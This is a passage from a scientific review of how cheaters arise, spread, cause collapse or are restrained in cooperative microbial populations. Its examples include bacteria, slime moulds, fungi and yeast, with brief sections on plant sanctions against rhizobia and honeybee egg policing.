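Laboratory mutants can also represent natural strains poorly. The cheater that O'Brien and colleagues used lacked the genes for both pyoverdine and a second siderophore, pyochelin. *Strain identity effects contribute more to Pseudomonas community functioning than strain interactions* reports that some natural strains that make little pyoverdine still bind about as much iron as certain producers, perhaps with other siderophores. It could therefore be wrong to class these strains as cheaters because their colonies aren't green.

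Cheaters can also arise without being engineered. One of the three that Ross-Gillespie and colleagues tested arose by spontaneous mutation during 19 daily transfers in iron-poor medium. Cheaters also exploit producers in living hosts. *Cooperation and virulence in acute Pseudomonas aeruginosa infections* reports that cheaters did better in insects that also carried producers than in insects infected with cheaters alone.

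The objection is therefore stronger against the media than against the mutants. Shaking a flask brings r close to zero, where the model predicts that cheaters will take over. Thick media and still compost are more like the places where these bacteria live, and cheaters gained less in both.

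## Experiments in which cheaters take over or leave the population fragile

Cheaters have driven laboratory populations of a soil bacterium to extinction and cut a fungus's spore production to about a third. In yeast, they did almost no harm until conditions worsened, but then populations with cheaters died out while those without cheaters survived.

### Fruiting bodies

When *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, its cells gather into mounds called fruiting bodies, each containing tens of thousands of cells. Only a minority become spores, which can survive until food returns. Jahan and colleagues put the loss at more than 90% of the cells.

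The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single amoebas that hunt bacteria in forest soil. Starving amoebas attract one another with a chemical signal and crawl together into a slug, which then becomes a stalk topped with spores. About 20% of the cells die to form the stalk, which lifts the other 80% and helps them disperse.

The cells that gather may come from different strains, and a strain cheats if it puts more than its share of cells into spores. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of cheater. A facultative cheater exploits other strains in a mixed fruiting body but builds a normal one by itself, so it can take over without ending cooperation. An obligate cheater can't build a normal fruiting body by itself, so if it takes over, the population loses its fruiting bodies. An early screen of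 slime-mould mutants identified more than 100 genes whose loss probably makes a strain a facultative cheater.

### Cheaters that cause their own extinction

In 2003 Fiegna and Velicer tested whether obligate cheaters of *M. xanthus* could coexist with cooperators. They used three cheaters that fail to make signals needed for fruiting and so produce few or no spores alone. When cooperators supply the signals, these cheaters produce more than their share of spores. Each mixture started with 1% cheaters and went through five cycles, each consisting of growth in rich broth and then five days of starvation.

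The three cheaters were each mixed with the same cooperator at the same starting share, but the outcomes differed. According to *MyxoEE-2*, the experiment's web page, some cheaters and cooperators coexisted because the cheaters' advantage depended on how common they were. Cheating also caused population crashes in which the cheaters died out and the cooperators survived. Jahan and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which the entire population went extinct.

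A crash can eliminate cheaters because they depend on cooperators' signals. Once cheaters are very common, few cells send signals and hardly any become spores. Any surviving cooperators can regrow and fruit by themselves, but surviving cheaters can't. These extinctions happened within five cycles, which is too short a time to tell whether the surviving mixtures would have lasted.

During the experiment, one cheater mutated into a new cooperator, named Phoenix. It replaced the original cooperator, and its cheating parent strain couldn't exploit it. The original cooperators probably made Phoenix's emergence possible by keeping the cheater's lineage alive through starvation until the mutation occurred. Researchers later traced the change to the control of a small RNA molecule that helps determine when starving cells start building fruiting bodies.

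### Slime moulds that stop fruiting

In an experiment published in 2011, Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues let cheaters evolve instead of adding them. They started 24 lines of *D. discoideum* from one clone and took them through 31 rounds of growth and fruiting, or about 290 generations. After each round they mixed the spores thoroughly and spread a million of them on fresh plates. This kept relatedness low, so a new cheater's neighbours were mostly cells it could exploit rather than its own descendants.

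By the end, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies alone, and in one line 69% couldn't. Mixtures of these lines with the ancestor produced far fewer spores as the share of non-fruiting clones rose. The percentages come from the end of the experiment, so they don't show whether non-fruiting clones had levelled off or were still spreading.

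Walker and colleagues later sequenced the evolved lines and found mutations in one gene, *grlG*, in more than half of them. Some evidence suggests this gene helps amoebas detect bacteria. The mutants might therefore have spread because they hunted better as single cells, losing the ability to fruit as a side effect.

To test this, Walker and colleagues examined lines from a similar experiment in which the amoebas moved to fresh plates every 48 hours, before they could fruit. Non-fruiting clones increased little over 30 rounds, which suggests that they spread in the first experiment by cheating during fruiting. The comparison isn't exact, because the first experiment used a laboratory strain and the second used wild strains. Researchers have found no obligate cheaters in natural populations of this species.

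### A fungus in which cooperators remain

The fungus *Neurospora crassa* grows as a network of threads. Threads from different individuals can fuse, and their nuclei then move through a shared network. A nucleus can cheat by getting into more spores while contributing less to the network's growth.

*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) compared eight lines of a normal fungal strain with eight lines of a mutant whose threads can't fuse. Each mutant spore grew into a separate colony, so nuclei shared a colony only with close copies of themselves. Twice a week, the researchers moved 1% of the spores from each line to a fresh tube. After 31 transfers, or about 205 generations, the mutant lines made as many spores as before, while the normal lines made about a third as many.

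All eight fusing lines contained both cheaters and cooperators. The cheaters made fewer spores than the ancestor when alone but mostly outcompeted it when mixed. They gained mainly by reducing the ancestor's spore production and only slightly by increasing their own. Two of the cheaters lost their advantage against a strain they couldn't fuse with, which confirms that they had relied on sharing a network.

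Bastiaans and colleagues then continued the fusing lines for ten more transfers.

| Line | Cheaters after 31 transfers | Cheaters after 41 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 87% | 36% |
| 10 | 28% | 16% |
| 11 | 32% | 21% |
| 12 | 52% | 9% |
| 13 | 63% | 100% |
| 14 | 19% | 10% |
| 15 | 16% | 5% |
| 16 | 15% | 38% |

Cheaters took over only in line 13. That line survived, since its cheaters could still make some spores alone.

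To find out why the lines differed, the team mixed cheaters and cooperators from lines 10 and 13 in different proportions. In line 10, the cheater's share grew when it was rare and shrank when it made up 90% of the mixture, as stable coexistence requires. In line 13, the cheater had an advantage at every proportion. The experiment therefore produced one well-supported case of stable coexistence and one takeover. Both types were still present in the other six lines, but in several of these their shares had changed too much between the two counts to be called stable. Cooperators may also have evolved resistance to the cheaters during the experiment.

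### Bottlenecks do not protect every kind of cooperation

The slime-mould and fungus experiments support the idea that high relatedness protects cooperation. A bottleneck, in which only a small part of a population founds the next one, can raise relatedness. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues asked whether bottlenecks help all of a microbe's cooperative traits or only some (*Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, 2026).

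They took *M. xanthus* through ten cycles in which it grew in broth, starved and formed spores, then germinated and preyed on the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Growth, spore formation, germination and predation are all partly cooperative. For example, growth and predation use secreted enzymes, and germinating spores release substances that help others germinate. At the end of each cycle, they transferred either 1% or 15% of the cells.

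Clones from the 1% treatment formed spores as well as their ancestor and grew better, but they became worse predators. Clones from the 15% treatment formed far fewer spores, but most of those tested became better predators. In a test of one clone from each treatment, practically all the spores from the 15% treatment germinated within four hours, while practically none from the 1% treatment did. Among 13 wild strains, those that formed more spores tended to germinate less well, so a trade-off between these traits may exist in nature too.

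The 15% treatment also produced exploiters. One clone formed few spores alone. When it was mixed with a better spore-former from the same population, it formed more spores and its partner formed fewer. Kalathera and colleagues describe the two types as coexisting, but they didn't test whether each could increase when rare.

It is unclear why the treatments had opposite effects. Even the 1% transfer contained about 100,000 cells, a much looser bottleneck than the single cell from which an animal grows. In the team's simulation, bottleneck size made no difference. The outcome depended on how much fitness cells lost by cooperating during spore formation and how much of the benefit of germination they kept for themselves.

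### Yeast populations close to collapse

A mixed population may look healthy and still be close to extinction. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, showed this with invertase-producing yeast and non-producing cheaters. In the 2009 experiments, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden had started each day's growth at the same density, so the population could not dwindle. Sanchez and Gore instead diluted each culture 667-fold every day, whatever its density, so a population had to double about every two and a half hours to avoid shrinking.

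Cultures containing only cooperators reached a steady size if they started with enough cells and died out if they didn't. When cells are sparse, they release too little sugar to feed one another, and each grows slowly on the 1% of its sugar that it keeps.

The team then followed 60 cultures for five days, or about 50 generations, starting them at different densities and with different shares of cooperators. The surviving cultures approached the same mixture, in which 8.6% of the cells were cooperators. Despite the many cheaters, the population was only about 3% smaller than one of pure cooperators, at 57,800 cells per microlitre compared with 59,600.

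The cultures overshot this balance repeatedly before settling. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (Allen and Nowak, 2013) explains why. When cooperators are plentiful, sugar is abundant and the population grows, but cheaters grow faster than cooperators. Cooperators then become scarce, sugar runs short and the population shrinks. In a sparse population, the sugar that cooperators keep for themselves gives them an advantage over cheaters, so their share rises and the population recovers.

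Recovery is possible only if the population doesn't shrink too far. Sanchez and Gore plotted each culture by its population density and share of cooperators. A boundary on the plot separates cultures that approach the stable mixture from those that die out. Near the boundary, there are barely enough cooperators to provide the sugar the population needs to replace cells lost to dilution.

Cooperators' share also rises in cultures on the side of the boundary where populations die out. Cooperators there outgrow cheaters, but too slowly to make up for the daily dilution, so a rising share of cooperators doesn't mean the population will survive.

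Cheaters bring a population much closer to the boundary. A pure culture had about 12 times as many cooperators as a mixed culture of nearly the same size. Sanchez and Gore diluted the cultures 32,000-fold on one day, then returned to the usual 667-fold. All six pure cultures survived and all six mixed ones died out. If cheaters made no difference, the six cultures that died would all be mixed in only about one of every 900 such experiments. From tests with ten strengths of shock, the team estimated that mixed populations were about five times less resilient.

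A lasting change could also kill them, depending on how suddenly it came.

| Change in daily dilution | Pure cultures that survived | Mixed cultures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 667-fold to 1,739-fold at once | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 667-fold to 1,333-fold, then to 1,739-fold ten days later | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The final conditions were the same, so the mixed cultures were capable of living in them. According to the team's model, stronger dilution moves both the boundary and the stable mixture. A sudden change leaves the old mixture on the wrong side of the new boundary. If the change is smaller, the mixture stays on the safe side and the population has time to reach a new balance, from which it can survive the second step.

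Sanchez and Gore tested only dilution, though they expect a temporary change in temperature, acidity or sugar to have similar effects. The population's size in their experiment barely indicated how little disturbance it could survive, so cheaters may leave a group fragile even while it remains productive.

### When a well-mixed population must collapse

Yeast cooperators can recover because they keep a little of their own sugar. Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017), in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, proved what happens in a model where they keep none. A chemostat is a vessel with a constant flow of food and liquid, like the one in Lynn and colleagues' model, but this one has no biofilm. Cooperators spend a fraction q of what they absorb on growth and the rest on an enzyme that digests the food, while cheaters spend everything on growth. If F is the growth rate that the digested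 food would allow a cheater, and D is the rate at which the outflow removes cells, then

net growth rate of cooperators = qF − D,

net growth rate of cheaters = F − D.

Cheaters' lead is (1 − q)F, which is positive whenever there is any digested food, so the ratio of cooperators to cheaters always falls. Eventually there are too few cooperators to make enough enzyme, and both types die out. This happens even if the population starts with only a tiny number of cheaters.

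Suppose q is 0.8 and the outflow, D, removes 10% of the cells per hour. In a steady population of cooperators, qF equals D, so F is 12.5% per hour. The first cheaters then increase by 2.5% per hour and double about every 28 hours. Without cheaters, the cooperators could persist indefinitely.

The proof still holds if the flow and the food supply fluctuate within limits, or if digestion takes several steps. But it requires perfect mixing, with no refuge such as a biofilm, and cooperators and cheaters must differ only in whether they make the enzyme. In the yeast experiments, cooperators outgrow cheaters when sugar is scarce, which cannot happen in the model.

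Schuster and colleagues knew of no continuous-culture experiment in which cheaters had caused a collapse, and of surprisingly few examples in other kinds of culture. One example was a collapse in *P. aeruginosa* cultures that use chemical signals to coordinate enzyme production. The theorem is best read as describing what happens when nothing protects cooperators, and most microbes probably have some protection.

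### How collapse can rescue cooperators

A crash can even help cooperators if it leaves the survivors in small, separate groups, because small groups are more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, which then share their public good only with each other. Suppose 20% of a population are cooperators and groups form at random. Only about one in ten million groups of ten cells would consist entirely of cooperators, compared with one in 25 groups of two cells and one in five groups founded by a single cell.

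Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, simulated a population that repeatedly splits into groups and mixes again. As cheaters spread, the population shrank until some groups contained only cooperators. These groups grew most, so the population recovered, and then cheaters spread again. Cooperation survived, but the population repeatedly collapsed and the share of cooperators did not stay steady.

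The team then built two strains of *E. coli*. The cooperator released a molecule that switched on tolerance to the antibiotic gentamicin. The cheater responded to the molecule but didn't make it. The researchers spread mixtures of the two strains across many small wells, let the molecule build up for 15.5 hours, then added gentamicin.

In the first round each well started with about 10,000 cells, so all the wells had nearly the same mix. Populations with more cheaters suffered larger losses, as did those that received more antibiotic. The team then set up the next round to match what was left of mixtures that had started with 20% cooperators. After the stronger dose, so few cells remained that many of the new wells contained only one type. Wells of pure cooperators survived the antibiotic much more often than wells of pure cheaters. Across all the wells combined, cooperators had usually increased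 and the population had recovered.

This supports the main steps of the simulated cycle, but the researchers didn't follow one population through repeated collapses. They confirmed the recovery directly in only a few sets of wells and otherwise estimated it from separate tests of pure cooperators and pure cheaters. They also did the dividing and remixing themselves. Some cheaters survived without the public good because they had mutated to resist the antibiotic, and such mutations would weaken the rescue if they happened often.

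## Policing, sanctions and metabolic limits on cheating

*P. aeruginosa* populations that feed on casein often avoid collapse, even in shaken liquid, because their cheaters tend to level off below half of the population. This may be because cooperators poison the cheaters, or because the mutation that turns a cell into a cheater also deprives it of something else it needs. Biologists have proposed similar controls on cheating in plants that host bacteria and in insect colonies.

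### Quorum sensing

Proteases, the enzymes that digest casein, work outside the cell, so a lone bacterium would lose most of its enzyme and most of the digested food. In a dense population, neighbouring cells feed one another. The bacteria use a process called quorum sensing to keep protease production low until they are numerous. Each cell releases signal molecules, which build up as the population grows. At a high enough concentration, the molecules bind to receptors inside the cells, which switch on genes, including those for proteases.

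LasR, the main receptor, switches on proteases and a second signalling system built around the receptor RhlR. Together the two systems control about 300 genes (Smith, Cozart and colleagues, 2019, *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*). A mutant with a broken *lasR* gene can't respond to the signal, so it behaves as if the population were always sparse. It saves the resources that would go into proteases and many other products, and it eats the protein that its neighbours digest. A single change in the DNA can produce such a cheater.

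In *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Feng, Kostylev and colleagues (2019) followed cheater mutants through 60 hours of growth on casein. Mutants that started at 1% of the population reached 24% in a day. Those that started at 10% reached 17% in 12 hours, and then neither strain had a clear advantage for some time. By 60 hours, the first group had risen to 27% and the second to 56%, mainly because cooperators died faster once the liquid had turned alkaline. The measured share of cheaters therefore depends partly on when they are counted.

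### Poison and antidote

In 2015 Wang, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Quorum sensing and policing of Pseudomonas aeruginosa social cheaters*, proposed that cooperators police cheaters with hydrogen cyanide. Yan, Asfahl and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase stabilizes cooperating populations*, later worked out how cooperators might survive their own poison. On this account, policing works as follows:

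1. In a dense population, LasR switches on the RhlR system.
2. The RhlR system switches on an enzyme that makes cyanide, which spreads to neighbouring cells.
3. Cyanide blocks an enzyme that cells use to respire oxygen. Blocked cells build up reactive oxygen compounds, which damage them.
4. Cooperators switch on a substitute enzyme, Cio, which works even when cyanide is present.
5. Mutants without LasR fail to switch on Cio, so the cyanide harms them more.

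Cooperators make large amounts of Cio only when their quorum sensing works and cyanide is present. In tests, added cyanide killed half of the normal bacteria at about 470 micromolar and half of the *lasR* mutants at 60.

Yan's group also tested how changing the growth medium or the cooperators affected the cheaters, both in the 2019 study and in *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2018).

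| Change | Cheaters | Population |
|---|---|---|
| None | Levelled off at about 20–40% | Kept growing |
| No ammonium sulfate in the medium | Passed 60% | Usually collapsed |
| Cooperators unable to make Cio | Reached about 50% in three days | Failed after day five |
| Copper added, which reduces Cio | Passed 60% | Collapsed |

Ammonium sulfate changes how the bacteria use the amino acid glycine, which they can either turn into cyanide or break down, releasing ammonia. When the medium already supplies ammonium, they make less of the enzyme that breaks glycine down, which leaves more glycine for cyanide. In earlier experiments, cheaters leveled off at 25–40% with ammonium sulfate, but without it they rose to 80% or more before the population collapsed.

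The evidence that the plateau is a stable mixture is incomplete. In the 2018 study, cheaters that started at 1% rose to about 20% in a week when the medium contained ammonium sulfate, so they can clearly invade. The evidence that they decline when common is weaker. In cultures that started with equal numbers of cheaters and cooperators, cheaters made up 44% after a day at the highest dose of ammonium sulfate, but the results varied by 11 percentage points either way.

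### Why poison alone would not hold a steady share

Cooperators make the cyanide, so there is most of it when cheaters are rare. Suppose a cheater saves s by not cooperating, and would lose k to the poison if everyone around it cooperated. If a share p of the population cheats, and the harm is proportional to the share of cooperators, then

cheaters' lead = s − k(1 − p).

With s = 2 and k = 3, the cheaters' lead is −1 when they are rare, zero when they make up a third of the population, and close to 2 when nearly everyone cheats. Cheaters therefore die out if they start below a third and take over if they start above it. For a stable mixture, they would have to do better than cooperators when rare and worse when common.

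Policing could still produce a plateau if each cooperator made more poison in response to cheaters, and the 2018 experiments gave some sign of this. The activity of the cooperators' RhlR system nearly doubled when 10% of the cells were cheaters, provided the medium contained ammonium sulfate. This happened even when a membrane separated the two strains, so the cooperators must have been responding to something dissolved in the liquid. To hold the cheaters' share steady, this response would have to more than make up for the falling number of cooperators.

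Policing might instead lower a stable share of cheaters that another mechanism maintains. Feng and colleagues found that *lasR* mutants gain less when they start out more common. A poison that reduced the mutants' growth by a fixed amount would lower their stable share, perhaps enough for the population to survive.

### Do cheaters lack the antidote?

Smith and colleagues tested whether cooperators police *lasR* mutants with cyanide. They mixed mutants and cooperators at a ratio of 1 to 99, using either normal cooperators or ones that couldn't make cyanide. The mutants did equally well with both, whether the cultures were well aerated, where the team couldn't detect any cyanide, or poorly aerated, where it built up to high levels. The original policing study had used well-aerated cultures. When the team continued the poorly aerated cultures for three days, it still found no sign of policing.

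Smith and colleagues then added 100 micromolar cyanide to separate cultures. The cyanide slowed normal bacteria and *lasR* mutants equally, while a strain that lacked the resistance genes hardly grew. Cyanide itself switched on much of the resistance, even without quorum sensing. If that is right, cheaters can resist cyanide whenever they are exposed to it.

Yan's group reported the opposite a few months later. At the same concentration of cyanide, 3.5 times as many normal bacteria survived as *lasR* mutants. The groups used similar but not identical conditions, and neither result disproves the other.

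The experiment with cooperators that can't make Cio doesn't show whether *lasR* mutants, which still carry the gene for Cio, can switch it on, because cheaters should spread in either case. If the mutants can switch it on, as Smith and colleagues concluded, they would be better protected than cooperators that have lost the gene, and would outgrow them. If they can't, removing Cio from the cooperators removes the cooperators' advantage.

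Longer experiments provide more support for cyanide's role. In *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing*, Chen, Traxler and colleagues (2025) transferred normal bacteria to fresh casein every day. Cheaters appeared after 20 days and then reached 20–40%. In four populations that couldn't make cyanide, cheaters appeared as early as day 10 and reached higher levels, and growth soon failed. So cyanide probably helps populations last for weeks, at least in this strain. Whether it does so by poisoning cheaters more than cooperators is much less certain, because other mutations also spread over that time and may interact with cyanide's effects.

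### A plateau that depends on the strain and the transfer

Most of these experiments used PAO1, a laboratory strain with a broken copy of the gene *mexS*, probably because someone once exposed its ancestors to an antibiotic. Bellamoroso, Kostylev and colleagues (2026), in *Inactivation of MexT in Pseudomonas aeruginosa PAO1 destabilizes cooperation*, repaired the gene and grew six populations on casein for up to 30 days. Five of the six failed, compared with one of six ordinary PAO1 populations. Five of six populations of PA14, another common laboratory strain, also failed.

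The repaired bacteria made far more pyocyanin, a toxin that may also harm cheaters, but cheaters gained a larger advantage over them. Bellamoroso and colleagues suggest that this happened because the repaired bacteria also made more of everything else that quorum sensing controls, which left more for cheaters to exploit and used more of the cooperators' resources. The sample was small, at six populations per strain, but the result makes it risky to treat PAO1's plateau as typical of the species.

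How well cheaters do also depends on the protease carried over between cultures. Each daily transfer normally includes some from the day before. In *Seeding Public Goods Is Essential for Maintaining Cooperation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Loarca, Díaz and colleagues (2019) washed it away before each transfer, and populations of PA14 and of a strain from a burn patient collapsed after seven transfers. Unwashed populations rarely collapsed, and only after 24 transfers or more. When they added a similar enzyme from another bacterium to washed cultures, growth recovered and the cheaters' share fell. Without leftover enzyme, cooperators took nine hours to start growing instead of two, and they grew more slowly when cheaters were present.

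Strains from patients behave differently. *Challenging the paradigm* (Guadarrama-Orozco, Esquivel-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) found that in one strain from a person with cystic fibrosis, non-producers, which had no disabling mutation in *lasR*, spread slowly, never became common and caused no collapse. Another patient strain uses RhlR instead of LasR to control cooperation. *RhlR-mediated cooperation in cystic fibrosis-adapted isolates of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports that in this strain, even cooperators that couldn't make cyanide outcompeted *rhlR* mutants.

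Chen and colleagues found another check on cheating in strain CI27, which lacks the genes for making cyanide. Its non-producers stayed below 10%. CI27 carries seven kinds of virus in its DNA, mostly dormant, and one of them, RC3, is especially harmful to *lasR* mutants. Bacteria with a dormant virus usually resist further infection by the same kind. In *lasR* mutants this resistance failed as the virus accumulated, and after six to eight days most of the cells in pure cultures burst. They don't yet know how LasR protects the cooperators.

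To test whether the virus would work in another strain, the team put it into PAO1 bacteria that couldn't make cyanide and mixed them with 10% *lasR* mutants. All 11 cultures with the virus kept growing, while all 11 without it had stopped by the fifth transfer. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated strains, since the virus was the main difference between the two sets. The experiment shows that the virus slows cheaters, but not that it would hold them at a fixed share.

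### Private goods under the same switch

The quorum-sensing regulator LasR controls genes for proteases and for some private goods, which benefit only the cell that makes them. One private good is Nuh, an enzyme that lets a cell feed on adenosine, a building block of RNA. A *lasR* mutant feeds as well as its neighbours on casein alone, but if the food also contains adenosine, the mutant can't use that part. Dandekar and colleagues (2012), in *Bacterial quorum sensing and metabolic incentives to cooperate*, found that this shared control of proteases and private goods can restrain cheating and prevent a collapse.

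Feng and colleagues confirmed that *lasR* mutants couldn't invade on a mixture of casein and adenosine, whether they started at 1% or 10% of the population. In a strain with ten copies of the gene for Nuh, *lasR* mutants grew as well as cooperators when each grew separately on adenosine alone, but they still lost when the two grew together. Something besides a lack of food must have held the mutants back, which the theory doesn't explain.

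*The Fitness of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Quorum Sensing Signal Cheats* reports that mutants that can't make the signal but can still detect it could cheat when adenosine was the food, while *lasR* mutants couldn't. Mutants that detect their neighbours' signals can still switch on Nuh, the private good needed to digest adenosine. The private good therefore limits cheating only by mutants that can't respond to the signal.

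Schuster, Sexton and Hense (2017), in *Why Quorum Sensing Controls Private Goods*, added this link to the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator earns an extra benefit q from the private good, whoever its partner is. It still pays c to cooperate, so

cooperators' lead = q − c.

If q is greater than c, cooperators win at every frequency and cheaters die out. If q is smaller, cheaters take over. In this model, the private good can protect cooperation completely, but it can't make cooperators and cheaters coexist stably.

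Schuster and colleagues doubt that quorum sensing's control of Nuh evolved to limit cheating. A mutant that makes the private good under a separate switch, whenever adenosine is available, gains more than q and spreads. A later mutation in *lasR* can then turn its descendants into cheaters that still make the private good, and the original problem returns. They think the control evolved for some other reason and restrains cheaters as a side effect. *Sharing the sandbox* suggests one such reason, that adenosine may be plentiful mainly where cells are dense.

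Cooperators can also limit cheating by producing a public good only when doing so barely slows their growth. *P. aeruginosa* secretes rhamnolipids, soap-like molecules that help a colony spread over a surface. The bacteria make them only when they are numerous and have more carbon than they can use for growth, a strategy called metabolic prudence. *Integration of Metabolic and Quorum Sensing Signals Governing the Decision to Cooperate* describes how the two conditions jointly control production. Because the rhamnolipids are made from spare carbon, a mutant that makes none gains little.

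In *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, researchers bypassed this control with a strain whose rhamnolipid production they could raise by adding a sugar. Colonies did best at an intermediate dose, where they made enough rhamnolipids to spread without using so many resources that the losses outweighed the gain. In the model, prudence reduces c. It can bring the cheaters' advantage close to zero, so that they spread very slowly, but it gives cooperators no advantage when cheaters become common.

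### When the majority gets the useful mutations

Cheaters can also lose for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Morgan, Quigley and colleagues (2012), in *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats*, grew *P. fluorescens* with a siderophore cheater in a medium new to the bacteria. Over two days, too short for new mutations to spread, the cheaters increased in frequency whether they started at 0.01% or 50% of the population. Over about 40 generations, cheaters that started at 0.1% or less declined, while those that started at higher frequencies increased.

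Rare cheaters can lose out when bacteria are adapting to a new environment. Mutations that suit the bacteria to it can bring large benefits, and they usually appear in whichever type is more numerous. If 0.1% of the cells are cheaters, there are 999 cooperators for every cheater, so the first useful mutation almost certainly arises in a cooperator. If the mutation brings a greater benefit than cheating, that cooperator's descendants take over. When Morgan and colleagues added a virus, which forced the bacteria to keep evolving resistance, cheaters did even worse.

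This protection works only while cheaters are rare, and the same process would protect cheaters once they were common. Because it favors the majority, it can't produce a stable mixture, though the mixture may look stable for a while. Smith and colleagues argue that useful mutations among cooperators explain why *lasR* mutants stopped increasing after the first day in most of their cultures. In the yeast experiments of *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, the ratio of cooperators to cheaters varied widely between mixed cultures, depending on which type happened to get the best mutation.

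### Who pays for policing?

If policing uses resources, a cell that makes the public good but not the poison does better than one that makes both, because other cells restrain the cheaters for it. Policing is then a public good itself and can attract free riders, a problem that also arises when people punish one another.

Researchers disagree about how much of a burden making cyanide is for the bacteria. Wang and colleagues concluded that it is a burden, and Yan's group cites slower growth and smaller final populations. Smith and colleagues found no difference in growth on casein between producers and nonproducers. The smaller the burden, the less explanation cyanide production needs. Yan and colleagues suggest that cooperators may also delay most of the burden until cheaters appear, because reactive oxygen compounds from poisoned cheaters seem to help trigger Cio production.

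Cyanide may also harm other species enough to make up for the resources used to produce it. In *Quorum Sensing Protects Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Smalley, An and colleagues (2015) grew *P. aeruginosa* with *Burkholderia multivorans* on food that neither species could use without *P. aeruginosa*'s protease. Poisons controlled by quorum sensing stopped *B. multivorans* from cheating, and cyanide contributed most to *P. aeruginosa*'s success against it. A strain that already makes cyanide to fight competitors can restrain its own cheaters without using extra resources.

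In other bacteria, policing seems to have evolved in response to cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment in which *Myxococcus xanthus* cooperators became able to suppress cheaters after cheaters had exploited them for a long time. The cooperators probably release an inhibitor, but nobody has identified it. This shows that selection can favour policing, at least where the policing cells get enough of the benefit.

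### Plants that cut off poor partners

Soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in small swellings on their roots. The rhizobia turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugars. Because one plant usually hosts several strains, a strain could supply little nitrogen and still get sugars from a plant that the others keep healthy.

In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans penalise rhizobia that don't fix nitrogen. They replaced the nitrogen around some root nodules with argon, so the bacteria inside couldn't fix any. These bacteria reproduced only about half as much as those in normal air, and the plants appeared to have reduced the oxygen supply to their nodules. Since all the rhizobia belonged to the same strain, the difference must have come from their failure to fix nitrogen.

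Other researchers accept the result but question whether it shows a defence against cheaters. Glen Weyl and colleagues argued in 2010 that a plant may simply send fewer resources to any part that returns little, much as it sheds a shaded branch. In 2012 Maren Friesen compared published measurements and found that strains that helped their hosts more also tended to do better, which suggests that successful cheaters are rare. Natural strains also vary in how much nitrogen they fix, whereas the argon treatment stops fixation completely. If two strains share a root nodule, a plant that cuts off its resources harms both.

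Whatever its origin, this response probably saves the plant resources, so the plant has no loss from policing to pass on. A rhizobium that fixes no nitrogen loses about half its offspring, whether such strains are rare or common. If this loss outweighs what the rhizobium gains by not fixing nitrogen, the response pushes cheaters towards zero, and they persist only if new mutants or strains from the surrounding soil replace them.

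### Workers that eat each other's eggs

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. As Smith and colleagues note in their account of policing, other workers suppress this by eating the eggs. The practice benefits the workers that do it because of an unusual pattern of relatedness. A worker's relatedness is 1/4 to the queen's sons, 3/8 to a full sister's sons and 1/8 to a half-sister's sons. If a queen mates with n males that father equal numbers of workers, the average relatedness to other workers' sons is

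1/8 + 1/(4n).

In bees, ants and wasps, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. If all the workers in a colony have the same father, their relatedness to each other's sons is 0.375, so they should prefer their sisters' sons to the queen's. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, that figure falls to an average of 0.15, and a worker that eats another worker's egg gets food and makes room for a closer relative.

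Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp in *Enforced Altruism in Insect Societies* (2006) and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing destroyed more of the workers' eggs. Relatedness between workers can't explain this, because fewer workers laid in species where workers were less closely related. The finding fits the idea that workers stop laying because their eggs seldom survive, though a comparison of ten species can't rule out every other cause. In honeybee colonies with a queen, policing has made egg-laying very rare but hasn't eliminated it, and fewer than one worker in 1,000 has active ovaries.

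## How common cheaters are in wild microbial populations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the strains and often the cheaters' starting share. Bacteria that make no siderophores also occur naturally. In surveys of soil, ponds, seawater and human lungs, they made up between about 2% and 60% of the strains sampled. But researchers have found no obligate cheaters in wild populations of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*.

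### *Pseudomonas* in soil, ponds and strain collections

For *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (2017), Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues sampled eight soil and eight pond communities on a university campus in Zurich. They grew the samples on plates with added iron, so that strains without siderophores could grow too, and picked 20 colonies at random from each community. Of the 320 colonies, 315 were *Pseudomonas*.

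The team grew each isolate with little iron and measured how much pyoverdine it made. Some isolates made less than 5% as much as laboratory reference strains. These non-producers and near non-producers appeared in 14 of the 16 communities, in both soil and ponds, and made up 8.9% of all isolates. The exact percentage depends on the cut-off, because production varied continuously from nothing to more than the reference strains made.

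To find out whether low producers could use their neighbours' pyoverdine, the team fed them liquid in which higher-producing strains from the same community had grown. The effects on growth ranged from a strong boost to complete inhibition. The team then gave eight non-producers, each from a different community, purified pyoverdine from two local producers, one whose liquid had helped them and one whose liquid hadn't. Pyoverdine from the helpful producers improved growth in all eight, while that from the others improved growth in none and slowed it in seven, probably because it bound iron in a form that the non-producers had no receptor for.

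The non-producers didn't always outcompete neighbours whose pyoverdine they could use. They grew worse than the producers when grown alone. In mixtures with a producer whose pyoverdine they could use, they won four of eight pairings and lost the other four. They lost heavily to all eight producers whose pyoverdine they couldn't use.

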